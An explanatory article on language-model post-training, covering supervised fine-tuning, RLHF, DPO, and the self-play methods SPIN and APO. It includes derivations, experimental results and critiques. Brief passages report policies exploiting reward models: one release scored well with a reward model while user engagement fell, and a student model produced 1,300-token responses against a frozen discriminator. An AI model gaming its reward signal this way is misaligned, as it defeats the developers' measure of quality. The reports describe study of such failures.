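# Self-play fine-tuning and adversarial preference optimisation: training a language model on its own outputs without a preference annotator

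## Training a language model from demonstrations and from preferences

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) and adversarial preference optimisation (APO) are methods for improving a language model that can already follow instructions. In each iteration of either method, the model answers prompts that already have a good response, and the training treats that response as better than the model's new answer, without anyone comparing the two. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced APO, and Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced SPIN in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. The losses of both methods come from an older practice in which people read pairs of answers and say which one they prefer.

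### Demonstrations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the prompt and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these along a whole response gives the probability of the response:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $m$ tokens, and $\theta$ is the set of the model's adjustable parameters. Researchers call $\pi_\theta$ the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and training moves probability from some responses to others.

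In an example from Chen and colleagues, the prompt asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The response in their training dataset disclaims any current data, names buses as historically the most popular choice, and mentions trains and taxis. This is a dataset response, meaning one that a person or a stronger model (here, an OpenAI model) wrote in advance. A model fine-tuned on the same dataset answered fluently with exact but probably invented shares: 55% by car, 23% by public transport, 12% by bike and 10% on foot. This is an own sample, meaning a response that the model in training generated.

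Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the policy to reproduce dataset responses. It minimises the negative log-likelihood

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{data}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, here over the prompts and responses in the dataset. The loss reaches its minimum when the policy's distribution over responses matches that of the dataset. Every token of the dataset response counts equally, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out in their survey. No term in the loss refers to the invented percentages. That answer loses probability only because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one.

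Demonstrations of this kind take skilled writing, and developers use fairly few of them. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on responses to about 13,000 prompts. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the company stopped at 27,540 demonstrations. Its staff had examined 180 examples by hand and found that the fine-tuned model's samples often matched the annotators' responses in quality, so they moved their effort to collecting comparisons.

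### Comparisons, rewards and the KL penalty

An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. This produces a preference pair, with a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. An annotator who dislikes made-up statistics would choose the answer about buses over the one with the percentages.

The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference of their rewards:

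$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95% of the time. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO below depends on this.

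A reward model is a separate network that estimates $r$. Developers typically take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to assign high probability to the annotators' choices by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the preference pairs. Reward models are much better at detecting large differences in quality than small ones. On Meta's helpfulness data, the *Llama 2* helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs where they judged one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% where they judged the difference negligible or were unsure.

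With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy to write responses that score well, subject to a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and the coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly this divergence is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring response or exploit errors in the reward model. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe a mild case of such exploitation in Meta's social chat characters, in which one release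 won more than 70% of comparisons according to a reward model while user engagement fell.

This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), worked well enough to become standard. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the outputs of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. RLHF is also cumbersome, because the common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, requires a developer to hold four models in memory at once and sample new responses throughout training.

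### Direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the three-step derivation in the notation used here.

The first step solves the penalised problem exactly. For a fixed prompt, define the distribution

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

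The policy $\pi^*$ is the reference model's distribution with the probabilities of high-reward responses scaled up, divided by the normaliser $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective for the prompt $x$ is $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. This result is little use on its own, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute.

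The second step turns the equation round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

so any reward function is recoverable, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, from the policy that is optimal for it.

In the third step this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels in the difference. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

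$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit reward of a response. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the predicted preference is 50%. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, and training doubles the probability of the answer about buses and halves that of the answer with the percentages. The implicit rewards then differ by $0.1\times\log 4\approx 0.14$, and the predicted preference rises only to about 53%. To reach 90%, the ratio of the two responses' probabilities has to shift by a factor of $9^{10}$, roughly 3.5 billion. Modest changes to each token's probability can produce a shift this large, because the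 probability of a response is the product of dozens of token probabilities.

DPO's loss is contrastive, meaning it depends only on the difference between two scores. The loss falls by the same amount whether the answer about buses becomes twice as probable and the answer with the percentages doesn't change, or the first becomes half as probable and the second a quarter as probable. In the second case, both answers have become less probable, and some other answer has become more probable.

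### Why preference pairs go stale

Basic DPO trains on a fixed collection of preference pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines on-policy data as pairs generated by the policy in training or a recent checkpoint of it. Pairs from another model or a much older version are off-policy. A collection that starts on-policy can become off-policy as training succeeds in changing the model. For example, once the model has stopped inventing statistics, a pair that penalises invented statistics lowers the probability of text the model already rarely writes. If the model has meanwhile started adding too many caveats, no pair in the old collection addresses that. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as optimising on an irrelevant distribution.

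Reward models have the same problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that a reward model trained only on samples from the original policy would later have to score quite different text. It therefore collected human labels throughout the run and retrained the reward model 19 times after the initial training. This mattered for summarisation but not for simpler style tasks, so the severity of the problem depends on how much the policy has to change.

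Nie and colleagues report that a reward model trained on comparisons up to late September 2024 correctly ordered 72.5% of the pairs in that month's batch, but only 57.2% in the mid-October batch, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the October comparisons to its training data raised its accuracy on that batch to 72.1%, but the updated model ordered only 55.7% of November's pairs correctly. The conversations came from a live product, so users' habits may have changed as well as the language model, and the drop in accuracy could reflect both.

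*CroCo* (2026) better isolates the effect of the responses' source. It trained a multilingual model, EuroLLM-9B, with DPO on pairs built from the model's own generations, then repeated the whole pipeline with pairs built from another model's generations. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own generations. When it was trained on the other model's, its scores never rose by more than 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly. *CroCo* attributes the gap to the source of the responses, not their quality.

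The obvious solution is to keep collecting comparisons. Meta gathered them for *Llama 2* in weekly batches, sampling responses from the latest models before each new round of tuning, and ended with about 1.4 million, roughly 50 times the number of demonstrations. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new annotations. The reward model was trained on all the pairs collected so far, but DPO used only the latest batches. Every round needs people to read and judge newly generated text, which delays training and adds to its cost.

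In online DPO, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses become the new preference pair. This saves labour only while the reward model stays accurate, so developers again have to keep it up to date. In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without preferences because a program can check the final answer or run the code. Most open-ended requests have no such check, including a question about commuters when the honest answer is that the model has no current figures.

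### The preset ranking

SPIN and APO create fresh preference pairs with a rule called the preset ranking, which always labels the dataset response better than the model's own, whatever the two responses contain. In each iteration, the current model answers a set of prompts that already have dataset responses, and is then trained on the resulting pairs. The updated model answers the same prompts in the next iteration. This replaces the rejected response in every pair, so the rejected responses stay close to what the model currently writes, while the chosen responses never change.

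In SPIN these pairs train the language model directly. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) describes SPIN as minimising the DPO loss with a winner from the SFT dataset and a loser from the previous version of the policy. In APO the pairs, alongside an ordinary set of human preferences, train a reward model, which then guides the language model's training. Both methods save on annotation only if the dataset responses already exist. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* notes that a good written response costs far more to obtain than a comparison. SPIN avoids that expense by reusing the data from supervised fine-tuning.

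The Southampton example also shows where the rule may give the wrong ranking. After one iteration of SPIN, Chen and colleagues' model no longer gave percentages. Its answer included a disclaimer about lacking up-to-date statistics, listed public transport, including buses, trains and ferries, as the most popular choice, and added remarks on cycling and walking. The researchers judged this closer to the dataset response, with more detail. If the next iteration used this answer, the preset ranking would still label it worse than the dataset response, and a reader might well disagree.

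Both methods take their overall structure from generative adversarial networks, which *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed mainly for images. A generator turns random noise into samples, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real data. Developers train the discriminator to tell real samples from generated ones, and the generator to produce samples the discriminator classifies as real. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}}+p_g)$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ are the probabilities of the sample under the real data and under the generator. When the two distributions match, this equals one half everywhere, so the discriminator does no better than chance and the generator cannot improve further. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches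 this point if both networks have unlimited capacity and the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, but they acknowledged that the proof does not cover real networks. They also warned that a generator trained for too long against an unchanging discriminator may collapse onto a few outputs, a problem similar to that of a stale reward model. In APO, the reward model is the discriminator and the language model is the generator. In SPIN, the same language model fills both roles at successive iterations.

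## Adversarial preference optimisation (2023): a reward model retrained against the language model

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (November 2023) introduced APO, a method meant to keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes, without paying people to compare new samples. In every round, APO retrains the reward model against the policy's latest samples.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why even unlimited comparisons of the original policy's samples may not solve this problem. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences perfectly has to make errors on some responses, and training makes it most accurate on responses like those in its training data. Once the policy writes different text, a different reward model would fit best, so the original one may not lead to the best policy.

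### The objective and its two constraints

In APO, the reward model $r$ and the policy $\pi$ push one quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_{r}\;\max_{\pi}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{gold}}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward of own samples. The second is the average reward of dataset responses, which the paper calls golden. The policy raises the quantity by writing responses that score well, and the reward model lowers it by widening the gap between the two kinds of response. Both work under a constraint:

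$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})<\eta_1,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_r)<\eta_2$$

The first constraint, familiar from RLHF, keeps the policy near the reference model. The second keeps the reward model's predictions close to human judgements, which limits how far it can separate dataset responses from the policy's own samples. Here $P$ is the true probability that people prefer one response to another, and $Q_r$ is the probability that the reward model predicts through the Bradley-Terry formula.

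Some constraint of this kind is necessary because the gap can grow without the reward model learning anything. If dataset responses score 2 on average and the language model's own samples score 1.5, multiplying every reward by ten widens the gap from 0.5 to 5. A Wasserstein GAN, a 2017 variant of the generative adversarial network, has the same difference of averages in its objective. It prevents this problem by limiting how quickly the score can change as the input changes (a Lipschitz condition). Under that condition, the largest possible gap measures the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability. APO's reward model does not meet the condition, so its gap is not strictly a distance, as the researchers acknowledge.

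APO more closely resembles generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon proposed in 2016. In GAIL, a discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from a learner's, and the learner is rewarded for actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. GAIL puts no explicit constraint on the discriminator, so the discriminator learns about good behaviour only from the expert's examples. APO also uses the human comparisons, and the ablation described below tests what happens without them.

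### The two steps

In the first step, the policy stays fixed and the reward model trains. The researchers replace the difference of averages with the ranking loss that ordinary reward models use. The constraint on the reward model also turns into a ranking loss, because

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_r)=-H(P)-\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log Q_r]$$

and the entropy $H(P)$ of human preferences does not depend on the reward model. The remaining term, estimated on pairs that annotators have labelled, is the usual loss. The full loss is

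$$L_{\text{RM}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{gold}})-r(x,y_{\text{own}})\big)\big]-\beta_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The first part applies the preset ranking to dataset responses and the language model's own samples. The second part, weighted by $\beta_2$, uses the original human preference pairs. The researchers expected dataset responses to be scarcer than these pairs, and found that $\beta_2$ had to be fairly large to prevent overfitting to the dataset responses.

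The ranking loss also limits the incentive to inflate rewards. Its gradient with respect to a pair's reward gap is proportional in size to $\sigma(-\text{gap})$, which is 0.5 when the two rewards are equal but only about 0.007 when they differ by 5. Pairs that the reward model already separates by a wide gap therefore have almost no further effect. With the original difference of averages, the gradient would be the same size for every pair, regardless of its gap.

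In the second step, the reward model stays fixed and the policy trains. The policy writes four responses to each prompt in a separate set, the reward model scores them, and one of three existing methods uses the scores:

- Rejection sampling fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring response.
- RRHF (rank responses to align human feedback) does the same, and adds a penalty whenever the policy gives a lower-scoring response a higher probability than a higher-scoring one.
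- DPO forms preference pairs from the scored responses and applies the loss derived earlier.

The researchers left out proximal policy optimisation because it ran too slowly on their hardware. All three methods compare the language model's samples only with one another. The preset ranking affects the policy indirectly, through the reward model, whereas SPIN has no separate reward model and puts the dataset response into the policy's loss. In the Southampton example, APO would label a careful sample from the language model worse than the dataset response when training the reward model, but that sample could still rank above three careless ones when training the policy.

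### What "no additional annotation" covers

Before the first round, APO needs a set of human preference pairs and a good response to each prompt that the reward model trains on. Nobody reads or compares the new samples in later rounds, so the abstract's claim that the reward model can adapt to the changing policy without additional annotation is true of those rounds.

The preference pairs came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, in which annotators chose between two replies from an assistant model. After cleaning, the researchers had about 86,000 training pairs. They used 20,000 to train reward models. From the other 66,000, they used only the prompts to train the policy, and they also took 10,000 of these pairs as a validation set.

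The researchers could not afford to have people write 20,000 dataset responses, so they had GPT-4 write them. About 5,000 calls failed because the dialogues violated OpenAI's content policy. For each of these prompts, the researchers randomly picked one of a few stock refusals they had written. When GPT-4 returned only a refusal, they asked it "why?" to get a more informative answer. About 1,700 prompts still had no GPT-4 reply, and for these they used the better response from HH.

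The preset ranking therefore placed a stock refusal above the policy's response on a sizeable share of the harmful prompts, even when the policy wrote a more specific and more helpful refusal. The cost comparison with ordinary RLHF also changes, because APO used 20,000 responses from a much stronger model in addition to the human preference pairs that the baselines had in the experiments.

### Results on 7-billion-parameter models

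The researchers trained two policies: Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's first LLaMA model, and Alpaca2, which they made by fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on the same instructions. Every reward model started from LLaMA-7B.

The unmodified reward model, trained on the 20,000 human pairs, agreed with annotators on 63.04% of the HH test pairs. The first APO reward models reached 66.73% with Alpaca's samples and 67.05% with Alpaca2's. A reward model trained on the whole HH training set, which has more than four times as many human comparisons, reached 72.34%. APO therefore achieved about 40% of the gain from using the whole set, which is a useful saving if the dataset responses are cheap.

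Calibration got worse. The researchers grouped predictions by confidence and compared the predicted probabilities with the actual frequencies. The average gap rose from 0.019 to 0.037 with Alpaca2's samples.

These accuracies do not directly measure the problem that APO addresses, because the HH test pairs contain replies from Anthropic's assistants, not from Alpaca or Alpaca2. A reward model could improve on those pairs without getting better at ranking the current policy's samples, and the researchers had no human labels for those samples to check this.

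The evidence about the policies is more direct. The table gives Alpaca2's results after one round. The score is the average reward from a separate model that the researchers trained for evaluation, and the original Alpaca2 scored 1.272. GPT-4 judged the wins, losses and ties against the original Alpaca2.

| Policy training | Reward model | Score | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Unmodified | 1.582 | 35.78% | 20.89% | 43.33% |
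| Rejection sampling | APO | 1.623 | 36.43% | 21.40% | 42.17% |
| RRHF | Unmodified | 2.201 | 62.77% | 10.22% | 27.01% |
| RRHF | APO | 2.302 | 69.64% | 9.53% | 20.83% |
| DPO | Unmodified | 2.445 | 68.86% | 14.90% | 16.24% |
| DPO | APO | 2.633 | 74.22% | 14.87% | 10.91% |

APO improved the score with every method, and the same was true when the researchers started from Alpaca. With DPO, the win rate rose by 5.4 points while the loss rate barely changed, so nearly all the new wins had previously been ties. With rejection sampling, wins and losses both rose slightly, and the difference is too small to mean much. The policy training method mattered more than the reward model, since DPO with the unmodified reward model beat rejection sampling with the APO one by a wide margin.

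The evaluation model was trained on HH and two other preference sets, one of them built with GPT-4, and GPT-4 also judged the win rates. Both measures could therefore favour a policy whose reward model had learned to score GPT-4's style highly. Human comparisons of responses to 100 test prompts also favoured APO, but that is a small sample.

### Training the reward model on the preset ranking alone

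The researchers trained several variants of the reward model to find out which parts of the loss mattered.

| Training of the reward model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs (unmodified) | 63.04% | 0.019 |
| Human pairs, trained for longer | 63.53% | 0.041 |
| Dataset responses against own samples only | 56.58% | 0.167 |
| Both, with the difference of averages | 63.94% | 0.067 |
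| Both, continuing from an earlier reward model | 64.17% | 0.057 |
| Both, starting again from LLaMA-7B (APO) | 66.73% | 0.033 |

Longer training on the human pairs added only half a point, so APO's improvement came from the new pairs and not from the additional computation. The new pairs, with their preset ranking, were useful only as a supplement to human judgements. Without the human pairs, the reward model's accuracy dropped to 56.58%, well below the unmodified reward model and not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Its calibration error was nearly nine times as high, and the researchers considered it too poor to train a policy with.

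A later theorem gives a likely reason. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, worked out what a reward model learns from the ranking loss when one source always wins. Take two possible responses, $a$ and $b$, to the same prompt. Let $\tau$ be the distribution of dataset responses and $q$ that of own samples. The pair appears with $a$ as the winner with probability $\tau(a)\,q(b)$, and with $b$ as the winner with probability $\tau(b)\,q(a)$. The loss is lowest when the difference in reward equals the logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities. The best possible reward is therefore

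$$r^*(x,y)=\log\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can represent any score.

This reward measures how much more typical a response is of the dataset than of the policy. Suppose GPT-4 writes in a certain format 80% of the time, and the policy does so 20% of the time. The reward for that format exceeds the reward for the alternative by $\log 16\approx 2.77$, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 94%, even if readers don't care about the format. If both sources make a certain error equally often, the reward doesn't penalise it. In an HH test pair, both replies come from similar assistant models, so signs of GPT-4's authorship help little in predicting which one people chose.

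Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, tested this explanation on HH prompts, again with GPT-4 writing the demonstrations. They argued that a reward model trained on demonstrations against the language model's own samples may learn to identify the source of a response from its verbs and formatting. They therefore fine-tuned the initial model on the demonstrations and labelled the fine-tuned model's samples as better than the initial model's. This ranking is still preset, but closely related models write both responses, so fewer irrelevant differences remain. When they used each reward model to select the best of several samples, this version gave the best results of the three they built from demonstrations, and matched or surpassed a reward model trained on human preferences. The difference in source seems to cause much of the problem, and a fixed ranking can apparently work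 better when both responses come from similar models.

The same difficulty can arise without a reward model. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 32,000 pairs in which a GPT-4-turbo response always ranked above the model's own. (Anchored preference optimization, a family of loss functions, is also abbreviated APO but is unrelated to the adversarial method.) With DPO, the model's scores on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, fell by an average of 6.9 and 4.4 points. Supervised fine-tuning on the same GPT-4-turbo responses raised the scores by 0.5 and 2.7 points. The researchers attribute the drop under DPO to contrastive losses exploiting any difference between the two responses, relevant or not.

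Sun and van der Schaar got a more favourable result from a similar set-up. In their experiments, DPO with GPT-4 demonstrations as the preferred responses and the initial model's samples as the rejected ones worked better than DPO on human preference pairs. They started from GPT-2 and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, which had much more to learn from GPT-4 than Llama-3-8B-Instruct did, and this may account for the disagreement. They also judged the results with reward models, whereas MixEval-Hard checks answers against known facts.

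### The game or the GPT-4 data?

APO's improvement could come from retraining the reward model against a changing policy, or from the 20,000 GPT-4 responses that the baselines lacked. In one relevant control, fine-tuning Alpaca2 directly on the GPT-4 responses, without a reward model, raised its score from 1.272 to 2.310.

The paper concluded that GPT-4's responses are more effective in APO than in direct fine-tuning, since APO with DPO scored 2.633 and direct fine-tuning 2.310. The other results weaken this conclusion. Direct fine-tuning easily beat APO with rejection sampling (1.623) and slightly beat APO with RRHF (2.302). On a second evaluation model, trained only on HH, the RRHF version beat direct fine-tuning by 1.813 to 1.696, but when training started from Alpaca, direct fine-tuning beat it on both evaluation models. Plain DPO, which used no GPT-4 responses, had already reached 2.445.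 It therefore accounts for 0.135 of the 0.323 points by which APO with DPO led direct fine-tuning, which leaves 0.188 attributable to APO.

Even that step provides little evidence about the adversarial game, because DPO and RRHF ran for only one round. Their reward models trained on samples from the original Alpaca2, before any policy update, so the policy had not yet drifted and there was nothing for them to correct. The headline results instead support a different but worthwhile finding, that pairing GPT-4 responses with the model's own samples makes a better reward model.

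Only rejection sampling ran for three rounds, and the gap between APO and the baseline widened with each round. Retraining the reward model could explain this, but so could repeated use of a reward model that was better from the start. The reward models' accuracy suggests that the first batch of pairs produced most of the improvement. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points in the first round, from 63.04% to 66.73%, and by only 0.8 points over the next two, to 67.56%.

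The three-round experiments also showed that a reward model's accuracy did not reliably predict how much it would improve the policy. One variant trained each round's reward model from the previous round's instead of starting again from LLaMA-7B. Its second-round reward model had an accuracy of only 63.61% but produced the best policy of that round. Its third-round reward model had a calibration error of 0.093 and did not improve the policy.

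Two further controls would have separated the effect of the extra data from that of the adversarial training. The first would fine-tune on the GPT-4 responses and then apply DPO with the unmodified reward model, using all the same data without an adversarial step. The second would run several rounds with an APO reward model that is never trained on new samples. The paper includes neither, so on its evidence the extra data could explain most of the gains.

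### Later versions of the game

APO was tested in 2023 on 7-billion-parameter models that are weak by current standards. Later researchers still alternate between training the reward model and the policy, and some of their experiments include controls that the APO experiments lacked.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, dropped the human preference pairs. Their method, generative adversarial distillation, trains a student model to imitate a stronger teacher. They used OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and could see only its text output. A discriminator learns to score the teacher's responses above the student's, with the same ranking loss as in APO. The student writes eight responses to each prompt, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more probable. Both models update at every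 step rather than once per round.

The researchers compared the adversarial method with supervised fine-tuning on the same set of about 200,000 teacher responses. GPT-4o scored each answer alongside a reference answer, with 50 meaning that the two scored equally. On held-out chat prompts, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 50.0 to 50.6 with fine-tuning and to 52.1 with the adversarial method. The teacher scored 51.7. The adversarially trained model also wrote longer answers, averaging 439 tokens against 319 for the fine-tuned one, and the scores are not adjusted for any preference the judge has for longer answers. Human annotators also favoured the adversarial method.

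Their other comparison isolates the effect of retraining. In one run, they trained the discriminator on samples from the fine-tuned student, then froze it and used it as an ordinary reward model. After about 300 steps the student was exploiting it, producing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. In the other run, the discriminator kept training alongside the student, and they saw no such collapse over thousands of steps. This is much better evidence for the adversarial game than anything in the APO experiments, since both runs used the same teacher data.

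This worked without human preference pairs, though leaving them out ruined APO's reward model, partly because the two tests differ. APO's ablation tested whether the reward model could predict human choices, whereas distillation requires only that the student become more like the teacher, and a reward for resembling the teacher suits that purpose. Ye and colleagues also first fine-tuned the student on the teacher's responses for one pass through the data, which removes many superficial differences between the two models' responses. Without this step, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.7 instead of 50.8. They attributed the drop to the discriminator telling the two sources apart too easily, which fits Sun and van der Schaar's account.

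Methods that aim to satisfy people's preferences, rather than copy a teacher, have kept human or model judgements in the loss. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) fits a reward model to human comparisons and demonstrations at once. The reward model fits the demonstrations well when the policy that is optimal for that reward makes them probable. Maximising the demonstration term raises the rewards of demonstrations relative to those of the policy's own samples, so the result is close to APO's two-part loss. If the weight on the demonstrations is zero, the method reduces to ordinary RLHF.

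*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) also sets a policy against a reward model that must stay consistent with preference data. The reward model minimises the policy's advantage over its previous version, so the policy has to improve even under the least favourable reward that the data allow. The reward model failed to learn effectively when the preference data had zero weight, much as in APO's ablation. With the preference data included, LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 48.4% after supervised fine-tuning to about 57%, compared with 50.8% for online DPO. The method still relies on annotation, since GPT-4 labels new pairs in every round.

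Other methods update the reward model without treating a dataset response as the winner. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts a reward model trained on older preferences to the current policy's responses during reinforcement learning. It reports faster training and better generalisation than with a fixed reward model. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) improves the policy and reward model together to counter the shift in the policy's responses.

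Retraining on the latest samples can leave the discriminator unable to catch earlier faults, a problem Ma and colleagues examined in distillation. If a student that used to invent facts starts refusing to answer instead, its latest samples contain no invented facts. The discriminator no longer trains on them and may stop penalising them, although the student could produce them again. They therefore filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from the previous 16 or so steps, while the student continued to train only on new samples.

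They tested this on two students of 7 and 8 billion parameters with three judge models. Using the older comparisons raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over the method of Ye and colleagues. In the training run they examined most closely, the discriminator's accuracy on new samples fell below chance once instead of six times. Their experiments also replicated the earlier method, which beat supervised fine-tuning on average under every judge, but by margins of 0.1 to 2.4 points. APO is prone to the same forgetting, because each round pairs the dataset responses with only the latest samples and restarts the reward model from scratch. The human preference pairs are the only part of its training data that carries over between rounds.

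## Self-play fine-tuning (2024): a model trained to tell dataset responses from its own

SPIN needs neither the human preference pairs nor the separate reward model that APO uses. It trains the language model directly on pairs in which the dataset's response is always ranked above the model's own. Chen and colleagues want the model's responses to follow the same distribution as the dataset's, and a score that separates the two sources is useful for that even if it predicts human choices badly. In APO's ablation, a reward model trained on such pairs alone predicted human choices only slightly better than guessing, which would otherwise give some reason to doubt that SPIN can work.

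SPIN starts from a model already trained with SFT on the same dataset. Chen and colleagues observed that such a model still writes worse answers than those in the dataset, and that more SFT does not close the gap. They looked for a loss that could improve the model further using the same responses.

### The main player and the opponent

Chen and colleagues describe each iteration as a game. The opponent is the current policy $\pi_t$, which writes an own sample $y'$ for each prompt $x$ in the dataset. The main player is a function $f$ that scores responses, and training should make it score dataset responses high and own samples low. In the simplest version, it maximises the average gap between the two:

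$$f_{t+1}=\arg\max_f\;\mathbb{E}\big[f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big],\qquad y\sim p_{\text{data}}(\cdot\mid x),\;\;y'\sim\pi_t(\cdot\mid x)$$

As in APO, this gap can grow without limit, and continued training would push the scores of own samples towards minus infinity. Chen and colleagues therefore minimise the average of $\ell(f(x,y)-f(x,y'))$, where $\ell$ is the logistic loss:

$$\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})=-\log\sigma(z)$$

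This is the ranking loss familiar from reward models and DPO. It never falls below zero and barely changes once the gap is wide.

The opponent then has to improve. Its new version should write responses that the main player scores highly, without moving too far from the old version:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[f_{t+1}(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_t(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

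This is the RLHF objective with $f_{t+1}$ as the reward and the previous policy as the reference model. The first step of the DPO derivation has already solved it. The best opponent is

$$\hat\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{f_{t+1}(x,y)/\beta}$$

As with DPO, the normaliser is infeasible to compute, and there may be no setting of the language model's parameters that produces the distribution $\hat\pi$.

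### Merging the two steps

Chen and colleagues avoid both difficulties by restricting the main player to scores of one form:

$$f(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}$$

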